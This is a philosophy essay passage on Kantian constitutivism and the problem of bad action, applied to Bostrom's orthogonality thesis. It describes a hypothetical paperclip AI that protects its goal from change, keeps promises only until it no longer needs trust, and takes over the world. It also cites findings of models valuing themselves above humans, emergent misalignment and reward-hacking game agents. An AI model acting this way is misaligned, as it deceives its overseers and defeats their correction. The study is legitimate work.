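Pauer-Studer describes the case most naturally. She thinks ordinary wrongdoing does not damage a person's agency, since someone can go through the whole procedure of moral reasoning and then reject the result. The official has gone further and given up the practice of morality, at least towards the people in the valleys. His *moral* agency is therefore defective, but the plan is entirely his own.

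A man who walks away from a game of chess cannot afterwards make an illegal move in it, so one might wonder whether we can still hold the wrongdoer to the rules of a practice he has left. On Pauer-Studer's account we can, because he still has reason to accept the practice's principles. But the weakest point in her account was already whether that reason applies to someone as secure as he is.

### Sidgwick's saint and scoundrel

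Korsgaard's answer also has a consequence for the official's responsibility. In her 1999 article, she says that an action is attributable to a person because it comes from the person as a whole, and she develops her account of good action from this idea. If bad actions come less from the person as a whole, they seem less attributable to him, and he seems less to blame for them.

Kant faced an older version of this problem. The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Kantian Conception of Free Will* (1888), objected that Kant used "freedom" for two incompatible things without noticing. Sidgwick called them Good Freedom and Neutral Freedom. People have Good Freedom to the extent that they act rationally. They exercise Neutral Freedom equally whether they choose good or evil.

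Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with the idea of Good Freedom in itself. He observed that we often call people slaves of their passions, but nobody has ever called a man a slave of reason. The problem arises when we also say that people do wrong by their own free choice. If a man is free only to the extent that he acts rationally, he can't be free, in the same sense, when he acts irrationally.

Kant needs Neutral Freedom when he writes about responsibility. He asks how a thief can be free when he steals if earlier events made the theft inevitable. He answers that earlier events determine only how the thief appears in time. The thief as he is in himself stands outside time, and his whole life expresses a character that he has freely chosen. Kant applies this even to people who were so depraved as children that others consider them born wicked, and he holds them as responsible as anybody else.

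Elsewhere Kant needs Good Freedom. He writes that a free will acts according to unchanging laws of its own, which are the laws of morality, and he sometimes treats the will and practical reason as the same thing. Sidgwick pointed out that a will "subject to" moral laws might still be free to break them. But if a free will *acts* according to those laws, a person who breaks them is not acting freely.

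Sidgwick thought that Kant's followers had to choose between Neutral Freedom and Good Freedom. If they keep Neutral Freedom, the scoundrel expresses himself in his life as fully as the saint does in his, and Kant's stirring idea that we realise our true selves by obeying the moral law becomes, in Sidgwick's words, "idle rhetoric". If they keep Good Freedom, they can keep that idea, but they lose Kant's explanation of why we can hold the scoundrel responsible. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick accused Kant's disciples of the same confusion, and added that a rational action stays rational even if earlier causes fully determined it.

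Kant's distinction in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) between the legislating will (*Wille*) and the power of choice (*Willkür*) helps with this. *Wille* gives us the moral law. Kant says it can be called neither free nor unfree, because it doesn't perform actions. *Willkür* adopts maxims and is free. The scoundrel's *Wille* gives him the moral law, just as the saint's does, but his *Willkür* freely adopts a maxim that goes against it.

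This removes the contradiction, because the will that is identical with practical reason is no longer the one that chooses. It also lets us blame the scoundrel. But Sidgwick could still ask whether the scoundrel uses his freedom as fully as the saint does. If the scoundrel does, obeying the law does not make anyone freer. If he doesn't, his choice is less free than the saint's, and we need to know why he isn't also less responsible for it.

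### A choice that is only partly one's own

Korsgaard's answer in *How We Can Be Free* uses both kinds of freedom. She thinks Kant at first tended to describe wrongdoers as driven by the laws of nature, and later realised this was a mistake. On his later view, every rational agent chooses the law he acts on, or at least allows it to govern him, so all rational actions, good or bad, are autonomous in a formal sense. Everyone has the same two principles, morality and self-love, and whether a person is good or evil depends on which one he makes a condition of following the other.

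This describes one side of the official rather well. He follows morality, paying his debts and keeping his word, only when this doesn't interfere with the plan. Kant uses "self-love" very broadly, so the term can cover the official's other principle, though it is an odd name for something he gave up a promotion for and gained nothing from.

The same passage creates the difficulty about blame. Korsgaard adds that people cannot really choose autonomously to put self-love before morality, so such a choice must be "partly an effect of outside influences". This raises a milder form of Sidgwick's objection. He worried that the wrongdoer was not free, whereas Korsgaard says he is free but his choice is not wholly his own. She openly uses "autonomous" in both a formal and a fuller sense, so Sidgwick couldn't accuse her of confusing them, but she needs to say which sense matters for blame.

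Suppose the fuller sense matters, and compare the official with a clerk who hates the plan but signs one of the official's transport orders for fear of losing his post. The clerk lives by prudence, which comes second on Plato's list of bad constitutions, while the official's tyranny comes last. If tyrants are the least unified of all, the official is less fully the author of the famine than the clerk is of his signature. If people are also less to blame the less fully their actions are their own, then the official's corruption reduces his blame, whereas most people think it increases it. This would be so even if the famine is so much worse that he still deserves more blame than the clerk overall.

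Kahn says Kantians could go even further and claim that bad values, unlike errors of judgement, make "holes in personhood", and that a person with enough of these holes is no longer an agent. He doesn't recommend this view. It would mean that the worst people escape blame altogether, and that we could only protect ourselves from them as we do from dangerous animals.

### Answering for one's constitution

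Korsgaard can reply that a person is responsible for the constitution he gives himself. A state that passes an unjust law can't excuse itself by saying that the law was only partly its own because its constitution was bad. Likewise, if the official is a tyrant, he made himself one and is responsible for what he does as a result.

A drunk driver who causes an accident has less control over the car than a sober one, but we don't blame him less, because he was in full control when he started drinking. For the same reason, Harriet still has to answer for the decisions she lets Emma make for her.

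It is harder to apply to the official, because we would have to find a time when he was, so to speak, sober. If he chose his present constitution under an earlier one that was also bad, that choice was only partly his own too, and we could ask the same question about the choice before it. Kant escapes this regress by placing the choice of character outside time. Korsgaard can avoid this strange claim because she thinks people constitute themselves anew whenever they act. The official made himself a tyrant again each time he moved another grain store, and each time he could have asked himself whether to go on.

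This is a good reply, but it bases his responsibility on the formal kind of autonomy, which he shares with everyone who can reflect and choose. If that is enough to make him fully responsible, then the degrees of action have no effect on blame. Korsgaard could accept this and say that the degrees measure how *well* a person acts, and that even a bad action is fully the person's own, just as a terrible novel is fully its author's work. She would then have to withdraw the suggestion that a wrongdoer's choice is partly the work of outside influences, or explain why those influences don't excuse him.

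Korsgaard's theory has one advantage here. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason*, Kant imagines a highly rational being who calculates how to get the most of what it wants and has no idea that a moral law exists. If the official were such a being, he could not have put self-love before morality, since he would have had only one principle. On Kant's account he would be dangerous but not evil. Korsgaard rejects the assumption behind this example because she thinks both imperatives are built into action. If she could also show that the categorical imperative leads to the moral law, nobody able to plan a famine could claim that morality had never applied to him.

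People also try to escape blame by saying that they sincerely believed they were doing right. Kahn accepts a general version of this excuse, on which morality can't require more of someone who has honestly done her best to find out her duty and acts on her conclusion. Combined with the claim that all wrongdoing is a mistake, this view might seem to excuse the official if he had convinced himself that the famine was justified.

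Kahn limits the excuse with an idea from student notes on Kant's lectures, though he is unsure whether Kant held it. A visitor to a foreign country may break the speed limit through an innocent mistake, but nobody can be innocently wrong about the most basic moral laws, because everyone's own reason contains them. Kahn takes this to concern *how* people reason, not what they can put into words, so someone might reason morally without ever having heard of the categorical imperative. Anyone who fails to reason in this way at all is either to blame for it or not acting as a moral agent.

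In a note, Kahn applies this to the *Führerprinzip*, the Nazi doctrine that the leader's will is the supreme authority. A Nazi who appealed to it in his own defence was either insincere, and so culpable, or sincere, and so admitting that he had given up his agency. That admission need not excuse him, because people can be responsible for giving up their own judgement. Our official couldn't use this defence anyway, because nobody ordered him to empty the valleys and he worked out every stage of the plan himself.

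### What psychology can add

A defender of Korsgaard might say that the official is only a philosopher's invention, and that real people who are this indifferent to others tend to ruin their own plans. Psychologists can test this by measuring planning and self-control in people with psychopathic traits, such as callousness and a lack of remorse.

Researchers often recruit subjects for such studies in prisons, where they are unlikely to meet people who plan well enough to avoid conviction. The best-known measure, Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, also scores impulsiveness and poor control of behaviour, so people with high total scores will tend to have poor self-control partly because of how Hare defined the scale. To find out whether *callousness* goes with incompetence, researchers would have to look at the traits separately and include people who have never been convicted.

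Korsgaard's claim is about what action is, so it has to hold for every possible agent. Even a well-designed study showing that callous people are, on average, much worse at carrying out long plans would not establish it, because an average allows exceptions, though the study would suggest that people like the official are rarer than we might fear. The finding might also have a cause unrelated to the nature of action. For example, the same features of the brain might affect both sympathy and self-control, in which case a creature with a different brain could be completely callous and plan perfectly well.

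## Competent agents with terrible ends: the orthogonality thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes the best-known example of such a creature, an imaginary artificial intelligence whose only fundamental goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. In the usual telling, it becomes far more intelligent than any human being and turns the whole world into paperclips, including the people, though it bears them no ill will.

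Constitutivists might argue that if the standards for action include moral standards, nothing could act so effectively for so worthless an end. Whether this follows depends on how they answer the problem of bad action and on exactly what Bostrom claims.

### What Bostrom claims

The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's claim that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could rewrite itself, would not stay intelligent for long.

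The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is logically possible, and it leaves open which goals superintelligent machines are likely to have. Bostrom adds in a note that it does not imply that giving such a machine any particular goal would be easy. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people infer a stronger claim from the logical possibility alone and so overstate the chance of hostile AI.

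Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers mean more by it. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest ache on any other day. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no side, since the man could still be a superb planner. Bostrom's intelligence is close to what Korsgaard calls efficacy, the part of agency she associates with the hypothetical imperative.

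Bostrom says that the orthogonality thesis can draw support from David Hume's view of motivation but does not presuppose it. Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act and that action always requires some desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and remain unmoved. Kantians reject Hume's view, so they could easily reject the thesis too if it depended on that view. But Bostrom describes three ways in which the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have desires strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs moved it to do. An agent might be highly intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that would motivate it. Or someone might build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponded to human beliefs and desires, even though it searched very effectively for ways to reach its goal.

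Bostrom even allows that there may be moral facts that motivate everyone who fully grasps them, but an excellent planner might lack the faculty for grasping them. A constitutivist can therefore say that the paperclip machine is not fully rational without disagreeing with him. She disagrees only if she says that this defect would make the machine less competent.

### The machine under each answer

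Suppose the machine starts out running the purchasing department of an office-supplies firm. For its first few years it is too weak to take over anything, so it honours its contracts, keeps accurate accounts and answers its engineers' questions. It starts breaking its promises once it no longer needs anyone to trust it.

If something counts as an action only when it fully meets the standards for action, the machine never acts. But then the woman who makes a false promise to get a loan doesn't act either, and excluding the machine isn't a good enough reason to deny that she does.

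Korsgaard's view that bad actions unify their agent less looks more promising, because it implies that the machine can act, but act defectively. If bad ends reduce an agent's efficacy, a machine with sufficiently bad ends would bungle its plans, which would limit how competent it could become. But if they reduce only its autonomy, the machine could have very little autonomy and still make an enormous number of paperclips.

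Korsgaard illustrates most of her bad constitutions with failures of efficacy. The prudent man gives in to temptation, and Jeremy comes home with nothing done. The machine need not have either problem, because it has no suppressed desires to break out and no rival ends to distract it. Bostrom also gives a reason to expect its end to last. If the machine still has the goal of making paperclips next year, it will probably make more of them then, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to that goal. He calls this goal-content integrity. The machine might be able to inspect and protect its own goals directly, whereas Parfit's young Russian nobleman had to rely on a contract and his wife's promise to control his older self.

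Bostrom adds that a program that could copy itself or change bodies might have little use for preserving any particular body. For some purposes, it might be better to count such agents by their final values than by their bodies or memories. Ten thousand copies of the paperclip machine would then be, in effect, a single agent unified by one obsession. Such an agent is an almost pure case of the tyrannical soul, and Korsgaard has yet to explain why a soul cannot unify itself that way.

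Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, suggests that one of the closest human approximations to the machine's dedication is the drug addict who robs his poor old mother to pay for heroin. He uses the addict to illustrate resolution, but the example also helps Korsgaard, who used an addict to show what losing control of oneself is like. She could say that the goal of making paperclips drives the machine as the craving drives the addict. She could also compare the machine with Harriet, since it takes its law from its programmers as Harriet takes hers from Emma. Both complaints are about autonomy, and an agent that lacks autonomy can still be effective. If Emma were a brilliant strategist, the strategies Harriet took from her would work just as well as if they were Harriet's own.

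Theories that define action by its aim differ in how well they fit the machine. It would achieve Velleman's aim of self-understanding very well, if it has that aim at all. Häggström thinks that people search for the meaning of life partly because they don't know what their final goals are, if they have any, and that a machine like this one would know its own exactly. It would therefore understand what it was doing better than most decent people do. Katsafanas's second aim, to seek out resistance and overcome it, is harder to attribute to the machine. He derives it from the way human drives work, whereas the machine would presumably take an easy way of making paperclips if it found one. Katsafanas would have to say either that the machine does not act or that the aim belongs only to human action.

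On Smith's theory, the machine can be an agent, but an ideal agent would want not to interfere with other people's rational abilities. His argument began with a man who wanted to believe that his business was sound, whereas the machine wants paperclips to exist, and falsely believing that they do would not help it. Smith could answer that an ideal agent must be able to cope with any desires it might come to have, including desires about its own beliefs. Even so, his theory gives the machine at most a reason to spare us. It does not predict that the machine will act on that reason, and the machine could ignore it without losing any of its skill.

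On accounts that appeal to a capacity or a function, the machine can act and still be defective. Lindeman suggests that a thing's history settles its standards. On that view, if the firm built the machine to supply offices, it has gone wrong when it destroys all the offices, just as Bachman's toaster did when it burned the bread. But this makes it a defective *appliance*, since the same machine would be in perfect working order if its builders had wanted the world covered in paperclips.

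Pauer-Studer's account of morality as a practice leaves the machine free to stay out of it. Her reason for joining, that we would otherwise be at one another's mercy, applies to the machine while it works in the purchasing department. The machine might even have reason to join sincerely. Bostrom points out that an agent whose goals others can read may miss good deals if nobody trusts it, so it might give itself a new final goal of keeping its promises and let others verify the change. A machine that did this would no longer care only about paperclips. But the machine has less to gain from our trust as it becomes more powerful, and it would have little to gain once it could take over the world.

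### Room for the swindler

These answers imply that the machine can act, for much the same reasons that they imply human wrongdoers can. A constitutivist could tighten the conditions for action to exclude the machine, but they would still have to count the official who starves two valleys as an agent. If his single-mindedness is compatible with action, it is hard to see why the machine's isn't. But if his single-mindedness rules out action, then nobody starved those people, and the constitutivist faces the original problem again.

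Some conditions on action might exclude the machine but not human wrongdoers. Perhaps only beings that are conscious, have bodies that can suffer, or can feel ashamed of what they do are able to act. Any of these conditions might be sensible. But if action requires consciousness and the machine has none, then an equally unconscious machine devoted to curing malaria would not act either. The condition would exclude the paperclip machine whatever its end was, so it would not show that competence and bad ends conflict.

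This dilemma has a limit, because the swindler and the official show only that terrible but recognisably human ends can go with *human* competence. Bostrom's thesis covers every level of intelligence and nearly every goal. A constitutivist could accept everything said about the official and still deny that anyone a thousand times more intelligent could remain like him. She would then need to argue that, somewhere above the human level, bad ends begin to impair an agent's thinking or the thinking begins to undermine those ends.

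### Calling it a shmagent

An easier reply is that the machine is not an agent at all. Korsgaard could draw this reply from her argument against the instrumentalist, that someone who takes means to ends merely as a matter of predictable fact is not following the hypothetical imperative. She could say that the machine very reliably produces paperclips but does not act on a principle, and so does not act. Bostrom's thesis is about "possible agents", and on this view the paperclip machine would not be one.

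David Enoch's objection to constitutivism shows what this reply concedes. As Silverstein (2015) presents the objection in *The Shmagency Question*, Enoch grants for the sake of argument that the constitutivist is right about what agency is and which norms come with it, but still asks why anyone should be an agent. He gives the example of a chess player in a building that is about to collapse. Her best chess move may be to advance a rook, but she ought to run. The norms of chess give her reasons only if she has a reason to play, and Enoch thinks that the norms of agency likewise give us reasons only if we have a reason to be agents. He imagines a "shmagent" who does not care to be an agent and is happy to perform "shmactions" instead of actions. The shmagent is as much like an agent as possible but lacks the feature that makes the norms of agency apply.

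Constitutivists often answer that agency is inescapable. Silverstein, who defends constitutivism, thinks this answer fails, because people stop being agents whenever they fall asleep or have a general anaesthetic. One can't deliberately stop acting without acting once more, but Silverstein also can't leave his office without first doing something in it, such as standing up, and that doesn't make his office inescapable. The paperclip machine doesn't even need to escape agency if it was never an agent, and Korsgaard's remark that choosing not to act is an action applies only to something that chooses.

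Paakkunainen, in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, has a better answer to Enoch. She argues that constitutivists don't need to supply a reason to be an agent. Objects can be red because of how their surfaces reflect light, although reflecting light that way is not itself a red thing. Facts about agency could similarly give agents reasons without any prior reason to be an agent. Such a prior reason wouldn't help anyway. If it came from the nature of agency, we would still have to explain how agency produces reasons. If it came from elsewhere, constitutivism would no longer be the fundamental account of reasons.

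Paakkunainen also doubts that it is incoherent for a shmagent to ask why one should be an agent. The shmagent might be a philosopher with a purely theoretical interest in reasons it will never use. She thinks the constitutivist can allow the question, because constitutivism does not depend on the answer. The constitutivist does have to explain how the nature of agency gives agents reasons, and the comparison with red objects shows only that Enoch has not proved this impossible.

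If Paakkunainen is right, constitutivism can be a good theory of what agents have reason to do even though it offers shmagents nothing. This defends the theory but doesn't protect anyone from the machine, because a constitutivist who called the machine a non-agent must accept that the reasons she derives from agency do not apply to it.

Hanson distinguishes between complying with a norm that belongs to an activity, transgressing it, and sidestepping it by leaving the activity. A chess player who should move her queen may leave to take a phone call and never come back. She hasn't moved the queen, but she hasn't played badly either. Prohibitions work differently. One can't do what such a norm forbids and sidestep it at the same time, because a player who makes a forbidden move with her knight must still be playing.

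Suppose, then, that the prohibition on killing is a norm of action. If the machine acts when it turns people into paperclips, it violates the norm. If it does not act, the same people die, but the machine has not violated the norm and is no more a murderer than an avalanche is, because the norm forbids a kind of action.

Hanson grants that if nobody could stop an activity, nobody could escape its norms by leaving. She thinks Enoch's objection is fairly good, though not decisive, if the complaint is that people could escape morality by leaving agency. But she thinks it fails as an argument that constitutive norms have no real authority even over those who stay, because Enoch supports it mainly with the example of chess, which could be a special case. The machine raises only the first worry, because it might never have started an activity that no human being could stop.

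### A machine that makes no moral judgements

Philosophers have argued similarly about moral judgement, with a similar result. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung considers an argument from three assumptions: there are objective moral truths, people can know them, and nobody can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without having some motivation to do it. The last is called moral internalism. On this argument, a superintelligent machine would know the moral truths, judge that it ought to follow them, and therefore want to. The assumptions are respectable. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, slightly fewer than favoured its rival.

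Dung replies that internalism concerns what *counts* as a moral judgement. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and give her friends sound advice, but feel no inclination to do what she says people ought to do. Internalists rarely deny that such a professor could exist, but they say she doesn't really judge that she ought to do these things, perhaps because she uses "ought" only to report what other people mean by it. If a superintelligent machine said that killing is wrong and then killed everybody to make paperclips, internalism would imply only that its remark was not a genuine moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting".

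Learning that the machine's movements were not genuine actions is not comforting either. But the machine's case might differ from the professor's, because Dung's reply relies on the fact that whatever the professor lacks has nothing to do with her intelligence. If genuine action required something that long and complicated planning also requires, a machine that could not act could not plan very well either. Several writers have argued for roughly this connection, though few of them are constitutivists.

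### Stepping back from paperclips

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that people who fear superintelligent machines use "intelligence" in two senses. When these people say that such machines are coming and will escape our control, they mean general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. They mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal, when they say that any intelligence could have any goal. Müller and Cannon think each claim is true in its own sense, but that the two are not both true in either sense.

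Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They argue that a machine that could take over the world would have to resemble the general. Suppose a Go program realises that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that it could win by bribing its opponent with money from a bank robbery. It is already thinking about much more than the game. Müller and Cannon ask why it should be able to think all this and yet never think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They call the line between the two kinds of thought arbitrary.

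This is very close to Korsgaard's account of self-consciousness, on which anyone who steps back from an impulse needs a principle to decide by. If a machine must be able to step back to plan very well, then the most competent machines will all need principles, and on Korsgaard's view they will have to be agents. A constitutivist could use this against the claim that the machine is a mere shmagent.

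Stepping back to look for a principle need not make the machine drop its goal, because it can adopt the principle "make as many paperclips as possible." This principle is universal and covers nearly every situation, so the machine meets the categorical imperative in Korsgaard's undemanding sense. To reject the principle, the machine would need a reason to think that people's lives have a claim on it, and supplying that reason would require the missing argument from the categorical imperative to the moral law.

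Häggström thinks reflection would normally leave the machine's goal unchanged. Suppose somebody asks the machine whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To answer, it needs a standard for comparing goals, and its standard is the number of paperclips produced. Keeping its present goal will almost certainly produce more. Dung agrees, and adds that Müller and Cannon show at most that the machine would be able to revise its goal, not that it would have any motive to.

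Häggström also explains why the Go program might never conclude that killing everyone has negative utility. We don't think less of an intelligent person because she never concludes that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then killing everyone doesn't have negative utility when the number of wins stays the same, and a very intelligent program will avoid believing that it does. But this assumes that "negative utility" gets its meaning from the program's own goal. Häggström recognises that a moral realist will object, and he leaves that part of the dispute unsettled.

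The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't come to see, by some more fundamental measure of value, that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, paperclips had never been its final goal, and its goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This makes it true by definition that reflection of this kind never changes a final goal. Korsgaard had already objected to instrumentalists who define a person's ends as whatever he goes on to pursue. If we likewise define a machine's final goal by everything it would ever come to pursue, we can't use the goal to predict what it will do. It would be better to say that the machine's goal is whatever guides its planning now, and to treat the effects of reflection as an open question.

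Häggström does describe one case in which the machine would change its goal. A more powerful machine that cares about ecosystems captures it and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds, but offers to build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the paperclip machine rewrites its own goal. The paperclip machine adopts the better goal of conservation because it works out that this will lead to more paperclips, not because of any moral insight.

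### Goals that change with understanding

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) rejects the assumption that an intelligent machine would keep its goal permanently. He thinks that what a goal means and whether it seems valid both depend on how the agent understands the world, so a machine that keeps learning may end up with a different goal.

He takes the point about meaning from Steve Petersen. Once a machine has used up all the paper and all the people who might have needed paperclips, the bits of wire it goes on making may no longer count as paperclips. If the machine decides that they don't, it will stop before it has converted everything. Technical definitions can't prevent such questions entirely, because they rely on scientific theories, and theories change. An engineer today who received an old order to remove the phlogiston from a building would have to decide what the order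 now meant.

This is a good reason to doubt that we could control a machine by wording its goal carefully, but it gives us little reason to expect mercy. A machine that decided paperclips need users might keep a few thousand people locked in sheds to use them.

Totschnig's second argument is more ambitious, and he considers it incontrovertible. He argues that a general intelligence would understand what goals are, including that a goal has force only because of some value behind it. It would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid to it. Korsgaard holds something similar about people who reflect on their incentives.

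Understanding that a goal lacks justification is different from giving it up. Dung's professor understands justification perfectly well. Suppose, though, that the machine does look for a value behind its goal. Totschnig says philosophers have thought values might come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own subjective will. He expects the machine to change its original goal on any of these views, but at least the view that values come from the agent's will gives no assurance that the new ones would include us. Totschnig doesn't claim that it does, and he concludes that we need not fear a paperclip machine but can't hope for an obedient servant.

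The orthogonality thesis would survive even if he were right about how such machines develop over time, because it requires only that a highly intelligent agent could *have* a terrible goal. A powerful enough machine might need only an afternoon to achieve such a goal.

### Whether bad ends make for poor learners

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, comes closest to saying that bad ends make an agent less effective. He suspects that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation have a common root. If so, we couldn't build a general intelligence first and add ethics afterwards, or remove the ethics without damaging the intelligence.

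His main evidence is about how children learn. By nine months infants can tell what other people are trying to do, and between about twelve and sixteen months they can relate means to goals. Other people are the most important part of a small child's surroundings, so a child who could not model them would understand very little of what happened around her. To model them well, she has to represent their points of view as distinct from her own. She also watches how people treat third parties and uses this to decide whom to learn from. By the age of three or four, children question rules they think are harmful or unfair, even when the rules come from an adult in authority.

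Railton adds that psychopaths tend to have serious problems with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes for themselves, though popular culture often portrays them as cool and brilliant. He admits that manipulative people with "Machiavellian" personalities can do very well for a long time, but they do so by exploiting communities that other people have built. These people are more likely to play the strategy that economists call rational in trust games, where players gain by relying on one another. No known human community mostly plays that way, and the communities that work together best depart furthest from that strategy. Similarly, a fleet of self-driving cars would learn to drive better if the cars shared their data than if each learned only from its own.

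This argument helps a constitutivist more than the others do, because it connects ethical sensitivity with the growth of competence itself. But although a learner needs to *represent* what other people want, it doesn't obviously need to give their wants any weight of their own. The swindler had to predict his victims' hopes very accurately, and he used what he learned against them. Also, the benefits of cooperation go to whoever cooperates. Because ten thousand copies of the paperclip machine would all want the same thing, they could share everything they knew and trust one another completely. They would form the kind of community that Railton says is good at gaining knowledge, without including any humans.

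Dung notes that Railton claims, in effect, only that a superintelligence would probably become moral by default, not that it must be moral. This claim about the machines people are likely to build is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, which concerns what could exist. Constitutivists, however, need a necessary connection.

Dung also thinks that current methods of building AI give some reason to expect systems' goals to vary independently of their abilities. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and receives numerical rewards, and training makes the more rewarded behaviour more likely. Designers can choose almost any reward, within broad limits. Systems trained to play video games have learned to circle indefinitely, and very competently, because this earned points. Dung leaves open whether designers could use just any reward to train the wide range of abilities a superintelligence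 would need. If they couldn't, those abilities would put some limits on the goals a superintelligence could have, and Railton would be partly right.

### What trained systems show

Large language models allow researchers to look for such limits directly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether the preferences that models express fit together. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, in one of which, for example, AIs gain the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models and made each model choose one, repeating each comparison with the order reversed. They then assumed that a model's utility for an outcome *x* varies around an average μ(*x*) with variance σ²(*x*), so that the probability of its preferring *x* to *y* is

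P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are equal, the model chooses each outcome half the time. If *x* is ahead by one unit of the combined spread, it chooses *x* about 84 per cent of the time. The better this formula fits a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. A model's choices form a cycle if it prefers a first outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Coin tosses would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the rate fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues also report values they call shocking, including cases in which models valued themselves above human beings.

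If bad values tended to make an agent's preferences incoherent, we might have expected the opposite combination. The result is therefore some evidence against that idea, but it is weak because the researchers mostly asked models what they would prefer and did not observe them pursuing anything. The man on the sofa could consistently rank health above comfort when asked and still not act on that ranking.

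The other experiment supports Railton's view a little more. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) builds on work by Betley and colleagues, who took language models already trained to behave well and trained them further on code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the researchers used secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as teaching material.

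This suggests that a model's dispositions are connected, so that changing one can change others. The comparison with teaching material is especially interesting for a Kantian, because Korsgaard holds that a maxim includes both an act and its purpose, and the flawed code was acceptable when its purpose was innocent. Something in the models seems to have been sensitive to that difference. But the behaviour that spread was bad, so the experiment doesn't support the hope that competence brings good ends. To find out whether bad ends reduce competence, researchers would have to compare the models' performance on difficult, unrelated tasks before and after the extra training.

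Neither kind of experiment can establish whether a language model acts. Researchers can count cycles and toxic answers without deciding whether the model chose on a principle or merely produced text, and a constitutivist who thinks it did the latter can accept all their numbers. Her claims are about what anything must be like in order to act, and no sample of existing models covers every possible agent. Bostrom's thesis is easier to support by experiment than to refute, because one very capable system with a terrible final goal would show that the combination is possible at that level of skill, while even a thousand well-behaved systems would not rule it out. But we would first have to establish that the system had a final goal, and a model can choose consistently between 500 outcomes without pursuing any of them for its own sake.
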